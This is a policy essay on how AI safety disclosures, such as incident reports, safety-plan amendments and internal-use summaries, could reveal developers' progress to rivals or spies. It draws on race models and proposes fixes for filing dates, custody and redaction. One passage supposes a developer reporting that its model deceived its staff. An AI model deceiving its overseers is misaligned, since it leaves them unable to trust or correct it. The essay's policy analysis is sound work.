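Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

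Each team values a safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means capability matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. With n teams, the model gives three rules, each with a maximum of 1:

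- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = μ / (en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risks.
- If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is the gap between the top two teams.

Suppose Larkfield and Osmere are the only teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2. Larkfield has a capability of 1.6 and Osmere 1.3. If each knows only its own capability, Larkfield chooses a safety level of 0.8 and wins, with a 20% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, Larkfield chooses a safety level of 0.3, equal to the gap between them, and the risk rises to 70%.

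Larkfield could lose if it chose a safety level above 0.3. At 0.4, for example, its score would fall to 1.2, and Osmere could win with a safety level just under 0.1. Osmere would take that risk because it gets nothing if Larkfield wins. If Larkfield stays at 0.3, Osmere could at most tie, by giving up all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster.

If Osmere's capability were 0.5, publicity would have the opposite effect. The gap would be 1.1, and Larkfield could choose complete safety instead of 0.8. Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these risks of disaster:

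| Conditions | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 10, e = 1 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The second row shows how much harm information can do. When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if the other is weak too. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, which happens much more often. Armstrong and colleagues point out that public information can be safer than private information if enmity is low and capability matters little, as in the third row.

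The model fits a stolen filing poorly because its last rule assumes that each team also knows what the other knows. If a spy copied Larkfield's model report without anyone noticing, Larkfield would have no reason to change its precautions, and only the thief's side would respond.

### When luck matters

In that model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny advantage decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They study two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and the weaker one sometimes gets lucky. State i's chance of beating state j is

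P = exp(m × k_i) / [exp(m × k_i) + exp(m × k_j)]

Here k is a state's capability minus its safety, exp is the exponential function, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Suppose the two states have equal k and one reduces its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if m is 1, to 65% if m is 6, and to 99% if m is 50.

States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that discover they are close cut their precautions drastically. In the main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. At lower m, luck matters more, so cutting corners gains a state less even in a close race, and the calming effect is stronger. As m grows without limit, luck stops playing any part and the results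 become those of Armstrong and colleagues. Their older model covers only this extreme case, so the two models don't contradict each other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when nobody knows what will work. A developer's next AI model is usually an iteration, which suggests that public information could be dangerous. But both race models assume a single race with one winner. An AI company that loses the lead one month can regain it with its next release, so it has less reason to risk everything on a single training run.

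They illustrate their results with history. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without starting a race. These cases fit the prediction that secrecy is safer between close rivals, but a few chosen examples can't test it. Besides revealing a capability, Sputnik also publicly embarrassed the American government.

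### A warning that is also a clue

Disclosures about AI often concern danger, but rivals can use them to infer a laboratory's progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds proof that its AI has a dangerous capability. If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, for example by patching vulnerable software. But advanced laboratories find such dangers more often, so the warning is also some evidence that the laboratory is ahead.

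A rival then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up, for example by bringing forward a training run. Speeding up is more attractive if the disclosing company is advanced but still close enough to catch. But the confirmed danger is a reason not to rush, because an accident would hurt both companies.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of laboratories with proof of danger that are advanced | 0.6 |
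| u | How likely the rival must think it is that the sender is advanced before accelerating pays | 0.4 |
| K_H | What an advanced laboratory loses if the rival accelerates | 2 |
| K_L | What a less advanced laboratory loses if the rival accelerates | 1 |
| C | The highest possible cost of reporting; each laboratory's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C | 4 |
| b | What a laboratory gains from warning, including any reward | 1 or 1.4 |
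| x | Share of warnings after which the rival accelerates | To be found |

A laboratory issues a warning if the benefit exceeds its reporting cost plus the loss it expects from the rival's response, which is K_H × x or K_L × x. When q is greater than u, Ding's main theorem gives

x = b / b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

The symbol b† (read "b dagger") is the benefit at which the rival would accelerate after every warning. Here it is 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2, or 2.8. If the benefit, b, is 1, the rival accelerates after 1/2.8 of warnings, or about 36%. If b is 1.4, it accelerates after 50%.

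In both cases, the rival believes there is a 0.4 probability that the sender is advanced. If the rival always accelerated, so many advanced laboratories would keep quiet that most warnings would come from less advanced ones, and accelerating would no longer be worthwhile. If it never accelerated, advanced laboratories would warn freely and accelerating would become worthwhile again. The only stable result is for the rival to accelerate just often enough to keep its belief at the threshold where accelerating becomes worthwhile.

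The table applies these figures to 1,000 laboratories that have found proof of danger, 600 of them advanced.

| | b = 1 | b = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 43 | 60 |
| Other laboratories that warn | 64 | 90 |
| Advanced share of those that warn | 40% | 40% |
| Times the rival accelerates | 38 | 75 |

Raising the benefit by 40% almost doubles the number of accelerations. A regulator looking only at the warnings would see more of them from the same mix of laboratories, and could easily miss the change in the rival's behaviour. The mix stays exactly the same only if all rivals have the same threshold. If their costs differ, the share of advanced laboratories rises slightly.

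The model has a second possible outcome when b is 1, in which every laboratory stays silent for fear that any warning would make its rival accelerate. Ding rejects this outcome as implausible because less advanced laboratories have more to gain from breaking the silence, and a rival should realise this.

### Compulsory reports tell a rival more

Advanced laboratories are less likely to issue voluntary warnings because they have more to lose. When b is 1, only 7% of advanced laboratories with proof of danger publish it, compared with 16% of the others. A sensible rival therefore treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than the discovery itself would be.

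A law that made every laboratory publish its proof would remove this selection, so the rival would learn more from the same wording. All 1,000 laboratories would report, 60% of the reports would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would accelerate after every report.

Compulsory disclosure could still reduce the overall risk, because defenders would act on all 1,000 dangers instead of the 107 that voluntary warnings would have alerted them to. It would do so only if this protection prevents more harm than the rival's haste causes. A voluntary warning offers some reassurance that it will, because a laboratory whose only reward is a lower risk of accidents will stay silent if it expects a warning to raise that risk. A legally required report doesn't offer this reassurance, because the laboratory must file it whatever it expects.

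The actual laws fall somewhere in between, because developers can redact their public risk summaries and choose how much detail to give. Advanced developers probably redact more and give less detail, which would bring back some of the selection.

In another numerical example, Ding adds a confidential way to alert defenders. Some advanced laboratories switch to it, and the rival accelerates after only 8% of public warnings, down from 61%. Ding assumes the rival never sees the confidential reports, so the result doesn't hold against an intelligence service that can steal them.

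Ding's model contains a single warning, so applying it to a combination of filings goes beyond the paper. The model suggests that a second clue could matter a great deal, because the first leaves the rival exactly at its threshold for accelerating. Suppose Osmere thinks there is a 40% chance that Larkfield is advanced, and then sees an amended safety plan that an advanced developer would be twice as likely to publish. The odds double from 2:3 to 4:3, or a 57% chance, and accelerating is clearly the better choice. An equally strong clue pointing the other way would lower the chance to 25%, and Osmere would keep to its schedule. But Larkfield would foresee this and might not issue the warning at all, so working out how often Osmere would accelerate requires solving a new model.

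Real warnings also tend to include more information than Ding's. When Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos Preview model could find serious software vulnerabilities, it also published test results, so rivals didn't have to infer its progress from the danger alone. OpenAI soon expanded its own programme for giving cybersecurity experts access to its models. Ding notes that it's impossible to tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

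### How information could calm a race

A rival that overestimates its opponent's lead may race harder than the facts justify. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds by 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this fear, which Soviet boasting encouraged, pushed the United States into a risky build-up. In 1961 American officials learned that the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This case and the earlier bomber gap are good evidence that bad estimates can drive an arms race.

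The missile gap is weaker evidence that good estimates stop a race. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after officials had learned that the Soviet Union was behind. By then the programme had money, factories and supporters, and the Soviet Union might still have caught up. An AI developer that has already reserved its chips might likewise carry on after learning that its rival is further behind than it had thought.

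Information can also make restraint possible by letting each side check that the other has slowed down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose technology earns more as it advances but also becomes more likely to cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm chooses when to stop, and stopping is permanent. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

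This reasoning fails if the news takes too long to arrive. The firm that stopped first would fall behind while its rival carried on unaware, so both may race until there is a disaster. If the news arrives soon enough, both firms stop, and the sooner it arrives, the less they overshoot the limit.

Trust complicates this result. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. If the example's rates are annual, the two firms can agree to stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. When it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race to disaster, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and faster news reduces what a firm loses by waiting. Below seven months, a firm does better by stopping first and letting its rival follow. The values are illustrative,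 but they show that making a race slightly more transparent can be worse than leaving it alone.

A later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows firms to slow down and speed up again. In its model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once AI gets ahead of it. Firms can keep pace with safety research or race. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival releases an AI model it has been using internally.

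A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead of L × (1 − g), where L is the length of the delay and g is the safe pace as a fraction of full speed. If the safe pace is half of full speed and the delay is eight weeks, the firm gains four weeks of full-speed progress before anyone can respond. Anthropic's released models were at least about that far behind its internal ones in November 2026.

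Whether the firms can sustain a safe pace depends on the danger. When it is high, they can do so however long the delay, though they may still end up racing. When it is moderate, they can do so only if the delay is short enough. When it is low, they can't, however short the delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, perhaps through an outside evaluator such as METR.

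The current rules do little to help competitors check whether their rivals are holding back. California's internal-use summaries are confidential, so Osmere can't see them and slow down in response. The public filings come too late or reveal too little. However, an intelligence service that stole the summaries could learn whether a foreign developer had slowed down.

Better information may also make agreements more attractive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model of Armstrong and colleagues a pledge that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The loser is then less badly off, which reduces the pressure to cut corners. If Larkfield leads by 0.3 with full enmity, its safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.48 when both firms pledge half the prize to causes they value 60% as much as keeping the money.

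Bova and colleagues find that firms often have reason to join a wider range of pledges when capabilities are public than when no one knows them, even though the leader might be expected to back out once everyone knows who is ahead. This depends on everyone trusting the winner to pay.

### The Navier–Stokes rumour

In at least one documented case, an AI company responded quickly to rumours of someone else's progress. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it began its own effort that day, with AI agents working on all the open problems in the set. It later moved agents from the other problems to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It had a solution about 88 hours after the first agents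 started. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once.

The rumour was wrong. OpenAI later learned that it concerned Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity, but had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem itself.

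This case shows that an AI company can redirect a great deal of computing power within days because of an unconfirmed rumour. It also partly supports the calming argument, because OpenAI was responding to an exaggerated report. But it can't show how often this happens, since companies rarely write about the rumours they ignore. OpenAI says it was also motivated by a sudden jump in the performance of a new internal model, so it might have tried the problems soon anyway.

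How much OpenAI knew is also in dispute. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that it took up the proof after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denies all the allegations and says it saw none of their work before they released it. If OpenAI knew about the method, it was responding to something more precise than a rumour.

This was also not a race to build a more dangerous AI. OpenAI tested a model it was already training, and says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place. Trying a mathematics problem for a few days is also much cheaper and easier to abandon than starting a frontier training run early, and a company would probably want better evidence than a rumour before doing that.

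## How could disclosure rules reveal less in combination?

Some changes would make filings harder to combine while hiding very little from regulators. For example, Larkfield could file on the same day everywhere, or an office could keep one copy of a summary instead of three. Delaying publication or withholding small totals would also keep information from the public, so those changes need a better justification.

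### Filing on the same dates

Two quarterly summaries together narrow down a date only if their periods start at different times. Larkfield can already avoid this overlap by using the same schedule for both states, though New York's office has to agree to any schedule other than the quarterly default.

With one schedule, the states may hear about a new model later, but the loss is small. If Larkfield starts using a model at a random moment, the next quarterly summary is on average about six and a half weeks away. If the two states' dates were evenly staggered, one state would hear in half that time. The other would benefit only if the first passed the news on, and California's law doesn't list these summaries among the reports its officials may share.

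Incident reports are harder to align because each deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident. In the earlier breach example, reports on 5, 6 and 8 May showed that Larkfield had learned of the breach between 3 and 5 May. If Larkfield had sent all three on 6 May, a thief would know only that it had learned of the breach between 3 and 6 May. New York's 72-hour deadline limits this added uncertainty to one day. A longer deadline would hide the date better, but officials would hear about emergencies later.

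### Publishing later

Delaying publication would only partly hide the clue in Larkfield's safety plan. Both states allow 30 days to publish a material change. Suppose Larkfield always waits about a month. Its models have come out within three months of each amendment, so they would come out within two months of publication. Osmere would have less time to react, but it could predict the release more precisely once it saw the amendment.

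Larkfield could remove the clue by waiting until the model's release to publish the change, but neither state allows that if the release is more than 30 days away. The public would also lose the chance to object to a weakened safety plan before the model came out.

### One form for everyone

A second filing reveals nothing new if it repeats the first. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write in *The new frontier* that New York's March 2026 amendment brought its law "neatly into alignment" with California's, so Larkfield can give both states nearly the same documents.

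Including the EU would be harder, because the AI Office asks for much more information. At present, a thief may need both a state's incident report, to learn that an incident involved internal use, and the EU's report, to learn which model it was. If one form contained both facts, a thief would need only one copy of it to learn them.

A shared form therefore helps only if it is short and leaves the details for follow-up questions. The AI Office would have to ask for the chain of events separately, possibly while an incident was still spreading. That would also require a change to the Code.

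Standard forms also make developers easier to compare. Larkfield and Osmere define their own risk tiers, so a thief with both companies' forecasts can't easily line them up. Common tiers would make it easier for the AI Office to compare the forecasts, but also for the thief. Regulators may well decide that the comparison is worth this risk, but they should take the risk into account.

A better disclosure form would start from what the authority needs to check. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that rules on training data often require disclosures that can't achieve the rules' own goals. They suggest either requiring more disclosure or finding ways to verify claims while revealing less. For example, a developer could say whether a particular book is in its training data without publishing the dataset. More questions would reveal more, though,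 and someone who could ask about thousands of books would learn a lot about the data.

### Accepting a federal report

The states can accept an equivalent federal standard only for incident reports. Neither state office can designate a European rule this way, so a report to the AI Office can't replace one to a state.

With a single text, nobody could learn anything from differences between the states' reports, but the risk of theft would hardly change. Larkfield now has to send an incident report to California and, from January, to New York. Under a federal standard, it would send the report to the federal agency instead of California, but the New York State Senate's text requires a copy for New York at the same time. Two offices would still have the report unless New York gave up its copy.

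New York has a decent reason to want its own copy of the reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration has opposed state AI laws and ordered a task force to challenge them in court. A state that relied on a federal agency for its reports might lose them if federal policy changed. As a compromise, the agency could tell New York that a report exists and let state officials read it on request, but New York would have to amend its law.

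Congress may also change the arrangement. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, one of them covering incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Overriding them could further reduce the number of recipients, but the states might lose reports that have no federal replacement.

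### Hiding small totals

A publisher can protect the companies included in a total by setting a minimum number of contributors. If only two companies, Larkfield and Osmere, report incidents, Osmere can subtract its own count from the total to get Larkfield's. With five contributors, it learns only the sum of the other four.

Withholding one figure often isn't enough to keep it secret. Suppose California reports seven incidents, five of them involving released models, and withholds the number involving internal use because those incidents all came from one developer. Anyone can subtract five from seven, so California has to withhold the five as well. New York must then withhold its own internal-use figure, because most incidents will appear in both states' reports. California's attorney general will also publish a yearly report on warnings from developers' employees, which could reveal the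 same event.

Current law allows the offices to do this. Their reports must be anonymised, but neither law sets a minimum number of contributors or requires the offices to coordinate. They could probably compare draft tables without exchanging the incident reports.

A strict minimum may, however, hide the most important incidents. If just one developer reported that its model had deceived its staff, the minimum would hide that incident, although safety researchers would badly want to know about it. New York's office may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could describe how the deception worked and how to detect it without saying when it happened or how many cases there were.

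### What competition authorities have asked for

Competition authorities have faced a similar problem. They fear that companies will stop competing if they can see each other's prices, while the concern in AI is that seeing each other's progress will make companies compete too hard. Publishing figures that don't expose any one company helps in both cases.

In 1996 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce American competition law, set out conditions under which they would not normally challenge surveys of prices and pay in health care. The table compares those conditions with a state's annual report on AI incidents.

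| Condition in 1996 | Would the incident report meet it? |
|---|---|
| A third party manages the survey | Yes, a government agency qualifies |
| The data are more than three months old | Mostly, but a January report could include December's incidents |
| At least five contributors to each statistic | Perhaps not |
| No contributor accounts for more than 25% of a statistic | Often not |
| Recipients can't identify any contributor's figures | Doubtful in such a small industry |

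The minimum of five developers would be hard to meet. In May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's data, from two companies, xAI and OpenAI. Epoch's data are incomplete, but a complete dataset might still include barely five developers.

The 25% limit is even harder to meet. If five developers report seven incidents, at least one of them must have reported two or more, which is at least 29% of the total and therefore over the limit. A state that adopted the 1996 conditions might have nothing to publish in most years.

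A three-month delay in disclosure would hide more in AI than in most industries. Anthropic's internal models improved so quickly in autumn 2026 that a three-month-old score would have badly understated the company's position.

These conditions are no longer official policy. The Justice Department withdrew them in February 2023, calling the health care statements "overly permissive" on subjects such as information sharing. The Federal Trade Commission withdrew them too, according to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, which objects that firms now have no guidance. In December 2024, the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

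In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public what new guidance should cover. They later extended the comment deadline to 21 May, as the law firm Pillsbury noted. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), ITIF urged the agencies to restore the 1996 conditions as a starting point.

The EU has no safe harbour for such exchanges either. Its guidelines require a separate assessment of each one, although aggregated and historical data are unlikely to count as sensitive, according to JD Supra. Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* adds that members of a data pool should normally see only their own data and the final aggregate.

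That design would suit the shared forecasts that the EU Code lets signatories use. A third party could collect each developer's estimate of when it will reach a given capability and return only the combined result. But the forecasts concern future plans, and the 1996 statement warned that exchanges of future prices were very likely to be anticompetitive. That warning may not apply to forecasts of capabilities, but developers would be wise to check with antitrust authorities before sharing them.

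They could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a plan. Several of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) recommended such letters for cooperation on AI safety, and most opposed a formal antitrust exemption. One asked for prompt replies. In 1996 the antitrust agencies promised health care providers an answer within 90 days, but an AI forecast could be out of date by then.

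### Who would check the combined effect?

Before an authority requires a new disclosure, a reviewer could also check what it would reveal in combination with others. The reviewer could apply the four-part standard for mosaic claims by asking which facts combine, what they reveal together, who could combine them and what harm would follow.

For example, New York's law suggests the state might require developers to send their safety frameworks to its office. The published versions would give the office nothing that Osmere can't already read, but the unredacted versions would put the hidden passages from every large developer in one place. A thief could compare these passages to see which developer was closest to a dangerous capability, and a foreign government might speed up its own programme in response. A reviewer who went through the four questions would notice the difference and could ask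 the office to specify the published version.

No authority is currently responsible for checking what disclosures under all the regimes reveal together. New York's law doesn't require its office to consider what other authorities collect before adding a reporting duty. California's Department of Technology must consider thresholds elsewhere when it reviews the state's definitions, but not what the documents reveal in combination. Both states' laws describe their duties as "cumulative" with those in other laws, which only means that a developer has to obey them all.

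The AI Office can't review a Californian rule, and China's regulator is unlikely to submit its forms to a foreign committee. A reviewer who held every confidential filing would also be an especially attractive target for spies. Most of the review needs only the blank forms and the public documents, because its purpose is to determine what the answers could reveal.

New York could start reviewing combined effects without a new law, because its office must publish recommended changes to the law each year from 2028 and could discuss those effects alongside them. A compulsory review would need legislation and would give companies another chance to delay safety rules. A time limit would help limit the delay, because the new duty would take effect at the deadline unless someone had made a specific and convincing case against it.

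### Keeping fewer copies

Stricter custody reduces the risk of theft without changing what officials may read. Suppose each office that holds a summary has a 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent. If three offices hold copies, the chance that at least one is stolen that year is 5.9%.

An access log, which records who opened a document and when, makes theft easier to detect. Both states must already restrict access to internal-use summaries. Neither law mentions logs or prevents an office from keeping one. The office should protect the log too, since even knowing when filings arrive can help a thief.

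Officials could also read the details at the developer's offices and leave without a copy. Both laws would still require the developer to send an internal-use summary, but Larkfield could keep it short and let officials read the full assessment on site. Neither law gives the state an explicit right to insist on such a visit.

On-site reading makes oversight harder. Officials can't easily search the document, compare it with last year's or consult it at night during an emergency, and Larkfield could change it after they left. To guard against that, Larkfield could give the office a digital fingerprint of the text, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word.

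### Noise and redactions

Adding random errors to figures could hide the exact values, but a developer that did this in its own filings would risk breaking the states' ban on misleading statements. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, but Larkfield would find it hard to defend a figure it had deliberately made wrong. An accurate range, such as "between two and five months", is much safer.

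The ban applies to developers, so a state office could add noise to its own totals if it told readers it had done so. But the totals are too small for this to work well. With a standard method and a privacy loss of ε = 0.1, the noise needed to hide a single incident would change the total by ten on average, so a true total of seven might be published as 17.

Redaction has a different weakness, since the required description can itself be a clue. Both states allow only necessary redactions, so Larkfield can't avoid giving Osmere that clue by removing the same paragraph from every version even when it contains no secret.

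### Could this excuse secrecy about danger?

A company that wanted to hide a danger could claim that revealing it would help a rival estimate its progress. The claim would often be true, since a dangerous capability also shows how advanced a model is. Courts let the CIA use a similar argument to withhold even information about its legal fees, which is good reason to expect AI companies to overuse it.

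California's lawmakers also saw some advantage in letting rivals learn from each other. Their findings at the start of the law list competition, along with accountability and public trust, among the things that greater transparency can advance. The learning by competitors that a developer might object to is therefore partly what lawmakers intended.

This objection is strong against delays, suppressed totals and redactions, because they keep facts from the people at risk. It is much weaker against shared dates and better custody, because officials still receive everything. The rules could therefore let companies use mosaic arguments to change how and when they report a danger to officials, but never to avoid reporting it. If Larkfield's model can break into hospital software, for example, Larkfield could withhold the training dates but would still have to warn the people who can fix the software.

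Disclosures can also be less useful than they look. Shen and colleagues note that rules often provide no way to check whether a company's disclosures are accurate, and that disclosure may not change what companies do. The public loses very little when a rule drops a detail that nobody can verify or act on, so dropping it may make sense even if the detail would help a rival only slightly.

### What should an internal-use summary leave out?

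In Larkfield's 2027 calendar, staff start using a new model in May, the states receive a summary on 30 June, and the model comes out on 1 September. Larkfield already has a lot of freedom over what to include in the summary.

| Detail | Use to the state | Use to a thief | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model has crossed a danger threshold | Officials can ask about safeguards and prepare | Shows that Larkfield has got at least this far | Keep |
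| Safeguards against misuse or escape | Officials can judge whether they are adequate | Says little about the lead | Keep |
| Date when staff began using the model | Shows whether the assessment came first | Helps to predict the release | State only whether the assessment came first |
| Test scores | Show how serious the danger is | Show how Larkfield compares with Osmere | Let officials read them at Larkfield |
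| Model's name | Links the summary to later incident reports | Links it to other stolen filings | Use a code name |

The public would lose almost nothing directly, because it doesn't see the summaries. A competitor that relies on lawful sources would lose nothing. An intelligence service would lose the most, since it could no longer use a stolen summary to compare the two companies' scores or work out when internal use began.

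The state would lose some ability to check Larkfield's claims. Replacing the date and the name seems worth that loss, as long as Larkfield uses the same code name in its incident reports. The state could then follow one model over time, although a thief with several summaries could do the same. Removing the scores is harder to justify until officials have a right to see them on request, because otherwise they would have to take Larkfield's word for how dangerous the model is.

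A thief would still learn from the shorter summary that Larkfield had a model past the danger threshold two months before its release. The state needs that fact, because it is the main reason for requiring the summary.
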